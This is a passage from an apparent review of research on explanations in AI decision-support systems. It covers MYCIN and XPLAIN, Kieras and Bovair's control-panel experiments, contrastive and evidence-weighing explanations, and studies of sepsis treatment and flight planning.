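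The missing strategy could mislead students too. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so it could ask about alcoholism before corticosteroids for no medical reason. The rule about alcoholism also required the patient to be over 17, because its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. The printed rule listed this condition alongside the medical evidence, so a student could easily conclude that being an adult makes the infection more likely.

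### The rule against tetracycline for young children

Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay about it in April 1975, soon after joining the MYCIN project. He understood all the words in the rule but could not see why it was correct.

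The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Tetracycline builds up in a young child's growing bones.
2. This permanently discolours the child's teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. The doctor should therefore not give the child tetracycline.

From a trace, the doctor would learn only that the patient is six and that the rule forbids tetracycline under eight. The causal chain shows that the rule only protects the child's teeth. If the infection might kill the child, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and Clancey says the doctor may have to prescribe the drug. The doctor can break the rule deliberately because they understand its assumptions. They also need facts that are not in the chain, such as how dangerous the infection is and whether another antibiotic would work.

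The chain also shows how seriously to take the age limit, which Clancey gave as eight in 1983 and as seven in 1993. A doctor who knows only the rule has to ask which number is right, but the reason behind it makes clear that what matters is whether the child's permanent teeth are still forming.

Clancey also describes a type of meningitis that unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the organism responsible, *Coccidioides*, by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A rule that linked the disease to travel would have failed, but a doctor who knew that patients had to come into contact with the organism could still make sense of the outbreak.

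### How deep a justification should go

Any step in a causal chain can be broken into smaller ones. Explaining how tetracycline builds up in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, and most doctors do not need that to decide on a prescription. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as why people don't want black teeth.

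Explaining why a rule works often means making the explanation more general instead of more detailed. One MYCIN rule links a low white blood cell count to infection by *E. coli* and two other bacteria. Clancey explains that a low count is one way the body's defences can be weakened, which can let bacteria already living in the body cause an infection. The same explanation covers the corticosteroid rule. A student who understands it has learned one idea instead of two rules, and can apply it to a patient whose defences are weak for some other reason.

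A justification can help people remember a rule even if it is false. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited the explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. Using the explanation to identify exceptions is riskier, because a student deciding when the sign might be absent would be reasoning from a process that doesn't take place.

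Experienced doctors often manage without justifications. When Clancey asked doctors why rules they believed and followed were correct, they very often couldn't say, or answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps behind a rule are usually the same from one patient to the next, so doctors don't need to go through them each time. Clancey thought that a student who always reasoned from the underlying causes would be slow at ordinary cases. Doctors turn to causes when something is odd, such as a mouth bacterium that has reached the heart, or to check that a finished diagnosis makes sense.

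### XPLAIN's stored justifications

In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) tried to build the missing justifications into a program. He compares an expert system to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The designers know the reasons for the system's rules when they write it, but they don't record those reasons because the program runs without them.

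Swartout's test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. Too much can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. In 1979, he had medical students and fellows use an earlier version and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could have described its calculation but could not have given that reason.

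The simplest solution is for a programmer to write an explanation for each instruction, but nothing ensures that the two match, and someone may change the instruction without updating the explanation. Swartout instead built XPLAIN, a program that writes the advice program and records how it did so. XPLAIN starts with a set of facts and a set of general methods. One fact is that both digitalis and high blood calcium make a certain kind of heart disturbance more likely. One method is to check for anything that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and lower the dose if it is present. XPLAIN combines them to produce an instruction to check the patient's calcium and adjust the dose. If the doctor asks why calcium matters, XPLAIN can look up the fact and the method that led to the instruction.

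These justifications explain the problem, and they also accurately describe how each instruction came to be in the program. The reasons a language model writes after giving an answer are not guaranteed to accurately describe how it reached that answer. XPLAIN requires people to state all the facts and methods explicitly, although they can reuse some of this work. Swartout expected most of the methods for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis to work for other drugs once someone supplied the facts about those drugs.

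A stored justification can still rest on wrong facts or methods. By 1993, Clancey had stopped thinking of justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He wrote that people can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. He came to see a justification as a record of why the designers chose a rule, which should include what was wrong with the previous version. He also wished he had taught students by giving them MYCIN and challenging them to find real cases where it failed and explain why.

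### Justifications persuaded auditors

*Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter in a book about MYCIN, mentions a survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions. Of the three kinds, justifications changed their attitudes most.

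This shows that justifications are persuasive, but not that they help people act well. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields where people cannot readily check whether a decision is correct. Fok and Weld would expect explanations to improve accuracy least in those fields, so a persuasive justification there could also increase over-reliance. To find out whether knowing the reasons improves what people do, researchers need to test how well people perform.

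### Forty people and a control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, ran a test of this kind without an AI adviser. People learned procedures for operating a device, and half of them first learned how the device worked. This was an explanation of the problem, because the device was what they had to operate.

The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. The usual procedure was to switch on the power, turn the selector to one of two settings, press the matching button, wait for the flashing to stop, and return everything to its starting position.

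Kieras and Bovair told 20 of the 40 participants that the panel controlled the phaser weapons on the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, which fed a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connected one accumulator to the phasers, and the matching button fired them. Three of the lights showed whether the ship's power, the booster and the main accumulator were working, and the fourth flashed when the phasers fired. The secondary accumulator had no light. These participants studied a diagram of the system and had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before continuing. The other 20, the rote group, learned none of this.

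Both groups then had identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They practised each until they had performed it correctly from memory three times in a row. Kieras and Bovair deliberately included unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. For example, when the booster was broken, its light stayed off when the power was turned on, but participants were taught to set the selector and press the button before reporting a fault. Someone who knew that all the power went through the booster could report the fault immediately.

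Participants took one test straight after training and another in which they were asked to shorten the procedures if they could. Thirty-seven of them returned about a week later for a third test, which had no instructions about short cuts. In the table, correct answers include successful short cuts.

| | Learned how the device worked | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
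| Correct on all tests together | 80% | 67% |
| Correct straight after training | 82% | 70% |
| Correct when asked to shorten procedures | 81% | 60% |
| Correct a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Short cuts used a week later, where available | 48% | 16% |

The explanation helped most clearly in the second test, when participants tried to improve on the procedures. The rote group became less accurate, while the group that knew how the device worked did about as well as before. The rote group had no good way to tell which steps they could safely leave out. A week later the difference in accuracy was smaller, but people who knew how the device worked were still three times as likely to take a shortcut when one was available.

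The explanation also made training more than six minutes longer. Participants took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn how the device worked, which saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. They later operated the panel about 3.2 seconds faster each time, so they would have needed about 120 uses to make up the lost time through speed alone. The explanation was worthwhile only for someone who would use the device a lot, or who cared about making fewer errors and adapting the procedures.

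### Where knowing how the device worked did not help

The explanation significantly sped up the learning of only three of the ten procedures. One was the first procedure participants learned. The others were the first two in which an accumulator failed and they had to switch to the other one. These took the rote group more than twice as long to learn. After a week, the rote group handled one of these two failures correctly 63% of the time, and the group given the explanation 100%. In normal operation with the main accumulator, the two groups did about equally well, at 95% and 99%.

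Both groups usually got one malfunction wrong. The instructions told participants to use the main accumulator, and its light came on, but pressing the button did nothing. The light showed that the accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers. The correct response was to report a fault without trying the secondary accumulator. A week after training, 11% of the responses from the group that knew how the device worked were correct, compared with 21% from the rote group. Most people in both groups tried the secondary accumulator. They seemed to have merged the malfunction procedures into one simple rule, which was to try the requested accumulator, then the other one, and then give up.

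The group that had studied the device had all the information they needed. Their instructions stated that nothing could fire the phasers if the phasers themselves were broken. But many people had at first missed the quiz question about the main accumulator's light, so they may have forgotten what the light meant or failed to think of it in time. Kieras and Bovair counted unnecessary steps as errors, but the simple rule was still reasonable, because trying the backup before reporting a fault took only a few seconds.

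Another kind of error was more common among people who knew how the device worked. They sometimes decided that it could not work, probably because they read too much into the lights, and reported a fault without pressing the firing button. This made up 28% of their errors but only 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works can make some aspects of performance worse.

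### Does the knowledge help only when people can infer what to do?

Kieras and Bovair argued that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use it to infer how to operate the device. In their second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the device took an average of 7.4 actions to find the normal procedure for the main accumulator, which needs at least 7. Four of the other five started with the secondary accumulator and took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needs only 5.

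People's comments while working support the argument. Those who knew how the device worked gave reasons based on the flow of power. One of them made the sensible mistake of pressing the firing button before switching on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. The others worked from left to right or tried every combination. Some decided that the device was behaving randomly or that the experimenter was tricking them.

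Even so, the two groups ended up with equally efficient procedures for the malfunctions. On their first attempts, people without the explanation averaged 23.1 actions per situation, compared with 9.2 for people with it. By the final round, the averages were 8.2 and 8.4. Trial and error was enough when people had time to practise and mistakes did no harm, but it would be a poor way to learn which drugs not to give a child, because a mistake could injure the child.

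Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested the argument more directly by separating the parts of the explanation. Some participants learned which controls and lights were connected to which components, some learned a *Star Trek* story about the physics of phasers, and others learned both or neither. They then worked out what to do in ten situations. This is the average number of actions they tried:

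| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the connections | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told about the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Learning the connections made a large difference, but the story had no significant effect, even though it was about as long as the other explanations and had its own diagram and quiz. It covered antimatter and the storage of energy in rings, but not which switch did what. The groups that did not learn the connections had only five people each, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the story. Kieras also discarded data from nine of the 39 participants, for reasons such as not understanding the instructions. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 6.3 versus about 20 actions.

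Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out procedures from the connections alone. It looked for a route that would carry power to the phasers, set the controls to open that route and, if this failed, used the lights to work out which part was broken. The points where the program had more to work out matched the points where people paused reasonably well, which makes it more plausible that people reasoned in a similar way.

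These results support the argument, but part of it is true by definition. Kieras and Bovair define relevant knowledge as whatever lets the user infer how to operate the device, so they can explain any failure by saying that the knowledge was not relevant. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, makes a similar move. Almost all earlier studies of text editors had found that explaining how the system worked did not help, and he suggests that the explanations were probably not specific enough, but he did not test this. The *Star Trek* experiment is better evidence because it directly compared specific and general information.

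Most people failed to infer the right response to the malfunction that both groups got wrong, although they had learned enough to do so. An explanation that makes an inference possible is therefore not always enough. People also have to notice that they need to make the inference, and a habit that usually works can keep them from noticing. Stating the conclusion directly might have helped: "If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers don't fire, don't bother with the other accumulator."

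An explanation can be false and still be useful, but it has to be right about whatever the person will use it to predict. A student can use the untrue story about bacteria eating glucose to work out that low glucose suggests bacteria. The diagram of the imaginary phasers correctly predicted what the switches and lights would do. Tetracycline's effect on teeth is a useful explanation because a doctor can use it to judge when the rule matters less. The chemistry of how the drug binds to bone would not change most prescriptions, so a busy doctor can do without it.

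### When people don't need to know why

Kieras adds that such knowledge is worth teaching only if the user will need to infer something. Almost anyone can make a telephone call without knowing how the exchange works, because the procedure is short and rarely changes. Some procedures also have no useful reason behind them. For example, the programmer may have chosen the keys for leaving a word processor arbitrarily, and knowing how computers work would not help a user guess them.

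People can also reuse steps from one procedure in another without any explanation of why they work. Kieras had participants learn the control panel procedures by rote, in different orders. The number of new steps in each procedure accounted for 69% of the variation in how long it took to learn, and steps participants already knew from an earlier procedure took little extra time. This helps people when a new case shares steps with an old one, but it doesn't help them recognize when a familiar step has become wrong.

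General knowledge can make people overconfident. In another of Kieras's experiments, electronics experts and novices operated several devices from written instructions. Some participants received every step in order, while others saw a short statement of the task and could ask for more detail. With a familiar radio, people using the second format took less than half as long. With unfamiliar devices, they could be 39% to 71% slower, because they tried to manage with too few instructions. One task was to connect an indicator light to a laboratory stimulator that had several possible sockets. Many of the experts read only the statement of the task, plugged the light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time trying to make it work. They knew a lot about electronics, but they needed the step-by-step instructions to know which socket this device used.

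## Comparing the recommendation with its alternatives

The reasons for a recommendation may support another option equally well. If a program recommends a drug because it treats three of a patient's symptoms, a doctor considering a different drug still has to work out whether that drug would treat them too. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one option is better than a named alternative. An example is "Both drugs treat the infection, but this one is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines."

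Most systems give one-sided explanations, which list the reasons for the recommendation without comparing it to an alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) argues that such explanations often leave out what the user wants to know. It cites psychology and social science research that found that people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this and not that?"

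### How to build a contrastive explanation

Buçinca and colleagues built contrastive explanations for a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these people is Natalie, who is 62 and retired. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, gets little exercise, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The program recommends Pilates and explains why it suits her better than resistance training. It does this in four steps:

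1. It scores each exercise by how well it matches Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences, and recommends the one with the highest score. It learned how much weight to give each feature from an exercise expert's choices for other fictional people.
2. It scores the exercises again with weights learned from the choices of ordinary people. The highest-scoring exercise, apart from the recommended one, becomes the alternative.
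3. It compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights for both.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short paragraph and adds any facts the reader may need, such as that Pilates makes muscles more elastic.

The scores in this example of the third step are invented:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 2 | 0 |
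| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suits her preferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The program leaves out features with a difference of zero, because they don't help anyone choose between Pilates and resistance training. The positive difference is the reason to choose Pilates, and the negative one is what Natalie gives up by choosing it. The finished explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation was longer because it also covered intensity and Natalie's preferences, but it did not mention resistance training.

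### Choosing the right alternative

The same recommendation needs a different explanation for each alternative. In the chess position with the fork, one player may wonder why the knight should go to c7 and not b6, where it also attacks the rook. Only the move to c7 attacks the king, and without that attack Black has time to give checkmate on a1. Another player may have wanted to push the g-pawn, and needs to know that this also prevents the checkmate but gives Black time to escape the fork.

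Many existing methods compare the recommendation with the option the model ranked second, which the user may never have considered. The system can ask users for their own answer first, but people tend to dislike this extra step. Buçinca and colleagues instead predicted the user's answer from choices other people made without help, and introduced it with the words "Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie." In medicine, the alternative could be the treatment in the standard guidelines, or a prediction based on the individual doctor's past decisions. A personal prediction might work better, since people's choices of exercise varied widely and a single model of the average person will often be wrong.

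### Did the comparison improve later decisions?

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628, after removing those who seemed inattentive or confused. Each participant chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 with the help their group received, then for five more without help. The researchers made 71.4% of the recommendations right. Participants working alone were right about 30% of the time.

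| Help during the 14 decisions | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Recommendation, one-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Recommendation, contrast with predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Recommendation, contrast with random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Recommendation, contrast with person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the recommendation contrasted with a predicted choice did significantly better on a five-question test afterwards than people who saw one-sided explanations. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question. The two groups did about equally well while they had help (56% and 58%), so the contrast had no clear drawback. The test came straight after the training, so the gain may not have lasted.

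There is weaker evidence that the program needed to predict the alternative. The difference between using a predicted alternative and a random one was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the person. Using the person's own answer guaranteed the right comparison but did no better than predicting it. People whose own answers were used also felt less competent and less free to make their own choice.

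None of the contrastive explanations significantly reduced over-reliance. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the predicted alternative was wrong too, and usually worse, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and gave people a reason to prefer one of them. In these cases, people with help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without help.

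### Explanations without a recommendation

People may also learn more if the system leaves out the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pictures of two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three different questions for each fact: one to test what they already knew, one with help from a simulated AI, and one to test what they had learned.

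The researchers tried a different form of help in each of three experiments. For comparison, the same participants answered questions about other facts and were told only whether their answers were right. The table shows improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

| Form of help | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI help |
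|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning. A repeat with new participants gave the same result. Someone who read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to work out which meal to choose. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who were given a recommendation could skip this step. They got the idea from a study of navigation aids. People in that study who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but learned more without them.

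The explanations in these experiments were already contrastive, since they gave only the differences between the two meals. Contrast alone is not enough to make people learn from a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues believe their own explanations worked because they addressed a mistake the user was likely to make. Repetition may also have helped, since trade-offs like muscle against flexibility could come up several times in 14 decisions, while the AI explained each nutrition fact only once. Neither set of experiments tested which of these mattered.

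Leaving out the recommendation helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, with improvements of 0.39 and 0.26 respectively. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments could not show what happens when people work from a mistaken explanation.

Participants also learned well, by 0.32 to 0.35, when they answered alone and were then told whether they were right and why. They learned nothing extra when they answered first and then saw a recommendation and explanation, although the procedure is almost the same. Knowing for certain that they had been wrong may have made them read the explanation more carefully. But a doctor choosing a treatment rarely finds out straight away whether the choice was right.

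### Criticising the user's own plan

Some systems start from what the user intends to do. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Perry Miller (1983) described ATTENDING, a program that criticised an anaesthetist's plan for a patient by discussing its risks and the trade-offs between them. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally as part of their teaching. Perry Miller saw social, medical and legal advantages in a program that did not try to tell doctors how to practise medicine. Another paper on the system, titled *ATTENDING*, suggests that doctors might accept it more readily for the same reason.

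Woods also favoured this approach. He cited studies of a university service that advised people on using computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. Woods worried that a machine's solution might make people stop considering other possibilities too early.

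When a system critiques the user's plan, it compares its recommendation with that plan, so it doesn't have to infer which alternative the user had in mind. The critique can also be short, because a sound plan needs little comment. But the user has to form a plan and enter it before getting any help, and a novice may not have one.

Later systems applied the idea to other kinds of care. A grant summary on Grantome describes two successors to ATTENDING, one for managing patients on ventilators and the other for choosing drugs for high blood pressure. *Critiquing* (1996), a thesis, presents TraumaTIQ, which commented on doctors' plans as they treated injured patients. Its evaluations of the plans helped predict how human judges rated the cases overall. This suggests that it noticed problems that mattered to the judges, but not that its comments improved treatment. *How to translate therapeutic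 recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes a program that checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and explains why a doctor should not prescribe a particular treatment. Its designers were still planning a randomised trial to see whether it changed what doctors did or how patients fared.

The closest recent test comes from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which one group gave their own answers before seeing the program's recommendations. They followed wrong recommendations 59% of the time, even though earlier studies had found that answering first reduces over-reliance. The researchers suspect that people were especially persuaded by explanations of why their own choice was worse. But the program's explanations always supported its own recommendation, whereas ATTENDING's covered the risks of the doctor's plan, so the result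 may not apply to systems like ATTENDING.

### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller objects that contrastive explanations are a form of persuasion. They usually contain only evidence for the recommendation and against everything else, so the user doesn't see the best case for an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues' explanations partly avoid this because they include anything the alternative does better. But they compare only two options and always conclude in favour of the recommended one.

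Miller illustrates the problem with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against as many options as you like, but never tells you which to choose. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

His example of a system like Prudence helps a doctor diagnose a mark on the skin. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions, without ranking them. The doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The evidence for it is the mark's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding. The evidence against it is an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour. The doctor can then look at the other conditions in the same way before deciding.

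Miller argues that comparing a recommendation with its alternatives suits the way good decision makers already think. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best results came from those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

A system can calculate such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. To get it, the system divides the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, then takes the logarithm. If bleeding is four times as likely with a certain cancer as without it, the result is positive and counts in favour of that cancer. A finding that is less likely with the cancer gives a negative number, and one equally likely either way gives zero. *Visual Evaluative AI*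 (2024) presents a working tool that uses this method to show the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the method. People who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who got recommendations, but they were also slightly more likely to reject the system's help when it was right.

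A larger experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people who could explore the evidence without a recommendation were not significantly more accurate than those who got only a recommendation. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 outputs that were 70% accurate. Those who could explore the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

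The two designs did affect how much evidence people wanted before answering "yes". Benk and Miller measured this threshold as c = −½(Z(H) + Z(F)). H and F are the shares of real and false themes that a person accepted, and Z turns a share into a number that is zero at 50% and rises with the share. A positive c means the person leans towards "no". For people working alone, c was about 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. When people could explore the evidence and also saw a recommendation, c was still 0.21 lower than for people working alone.

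People working alone leaned heavily towards "no", and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on which mistakes are worse. In their example of an analyst trying to identify a suspect, a lower threshold for saying "yes" could lead to more false accusations.

Miller accepts that weighing evidence will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. A doctor with a full waiting room may be less willing to choose Prudence than someone in a lecture hall. The latest work is still at the design stage. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin,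 Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal models of argument so that several systems could debate the hypotheses and users could challenge the result.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

The alternative a user has in mind is sometimes a modified version of the recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients whose cases came from hospital records. They decided whether to start, increase, reduce or leave unchanged the patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For three of the patients, they also saw a program's recommendation. The program sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, estimates the value of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses over the next four hours.

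The clinicians made the same choice as the program on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation, and 33% of the time when they didn't. Their comments showed that the program had more influence than this difference suggests. Seven clinicians ignored the program, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve decided separately about different parts of the recommendation, which the researchers call negotiating.

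In 14 of their 36 decisions, these twelve agreed with the program about one treatment but not the other. Some agreed with a treatment but rejected the dose. One doctor was happy to let the program set the amount of fluid when they agreed that the patient needed it. Another would have given fluids first and added a vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond.

The study can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients. The researchers also chose cases in which the program disagreed with common practice, which gave clinicians more to negotiate about.

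To accept part of a recommendation sensibly, a clinician needs to know what each part contributes. One of the program's explanations was a chart of the measurements that most influenced how it classified the patient. Clinicians rated the program more useful with this chart than without it, but the chart explained the classification, not the recommended treatment. One clinician wanted to know why a low blood urea nitrogen level was a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart did not answer this contrastive question, and the clinician rejected the advice.

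Another chart came closer by showing the program's scores for five treatments, along with how often doctors had chosen each one for similar patients. A clinician could see how much worse the program rated fluids alone than fluids with a vasopressor. Several clinicians found this helpful, though others worried that showing what most doctors do would teach novices common mistakes.

Clinicians also need to know whether the exact dose matters. One of the program's standard doses was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a program should recommend only the type of treatment unless the dose is known to affect survival.

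Timing is harder to compare because the program made one recommendation for each four-hour period. It could score fluids without a vasopressor, but not a plan to give fluids now and add a vasopressor two hours later if the patient's blood pressure stayed low. The researchers propose comparing the value of starting both treatments at once with the value of starting one after the other.

Some information clinicians wanted was not in the program. Eleven said they would examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. For them, the most useful comparison would include which bedside results favoured fluids and which favoured vasopressors.

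## Stating the assumptions and limits of the advice

The sepsis program could not take in what a doctor learned at the bedside, so its advice could be wrong when that information mattered. Researchers call a system brittle when it tends to give poor advice in situations its designers did not anticipate. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, lists four causes. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, misjudge how the system will behave in it, make a programming mistake, or deliberately simplify the problem, either to save time or money or because the technology can't handle the full version. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, add that all such systems are brittle to some degree, because every model of the world leaves something out.

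A user who sees only the answer can't tell what the system left out. "Give 500 ml of fluid" reads the same whether the program accounted for the patient's weak heart or had no information about it. Woods suggested that a user might spot a bad answer because it looks odd for that type of problem, or because the user knows from experience that the machine usually fails in such cases. But many wrong answers look normal, and users gain that experience only by finding out about earlier failures.

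### A route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots use a tool for changing a flight's route after take-off. It showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated how much time and fuel each route would take. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route point by point.
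- **On request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the tool for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** The tool also proposed a route at the start, which avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The tool assumed the forecast was correct, so it made no allowance for the storms growing and closing the gap, as summer storms in Texas can do. Layton and colleagues chose the case because they considered this a poor route.

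| Version | Chose the eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

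The first case gives stronger evidence that the proposals affected how pilots thought. The tool's route passed just north of a storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get a proposal chose it, compared with two of the ten who sketched. Six of the sketchers flew further north, and their comments showed that they were allowing for the storm to move. Both routes were reasonable, but most pilots in the other groups had not considered the storm's movement.

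Layton and colleagues attribute this to what each version made pilots look at. Sketchers had to choose the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where it turned south near the storm. They saw how close the route came to the storm and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Four of the ten sketchers worked out routes both north and south of the storm, while none of the other 20 pilots did.

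An early proposal therefore reduced the pilots' own search in the first case but not in the third, where nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out an alternative. Several of them drew or requested a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it. They then fell back on the tool's eastern route without asking how reliable the forecast was there. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. These pilots examined alternatives rather than following the tool blindly, but nothing prompted them to consider the forecast's reliability, which the tool had ignored.

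Removing the proposals would not have solved the problem. One sketcher chose the eastern route with no prompting, and another flew around the whole storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three sketchers had not looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues suggest that the tool should instead show the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them.

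### Does it help to try the problem first?

Smith's 1997 paper covers 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that an early recommendation affects both how people understand the situation and how they compare the options. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. According to Hayes and colleagues, this effect seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer.

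Hayes and colleagues then looked for the same benefit with Weasel, a program that lists the positions an enemy force might take up. Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force drew up such lists for three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel's list left out plans in which the enemy defended every approach. Only one person omitted these plans when working by hand, but more did with Weasel's help. The paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another.

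Four of the five had written their own list before seeing Weasel's, so working first did not protect those four. But two of the three procedures had people work first, so four out of five is about what we'd expect if the order made no difference. With so few people, the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

Participants also had a one-page list of the fixed rules that Weasel followed, such as which kind of unit must lead. Hayes and colleagues did not test anyone without this page, so its effect is unknown. To discover that Weasel had not considered an enemy who defends every approach, a reader would have had to work out which plans were missing from those Weasel listed. A direct warning would have been much easier to use.

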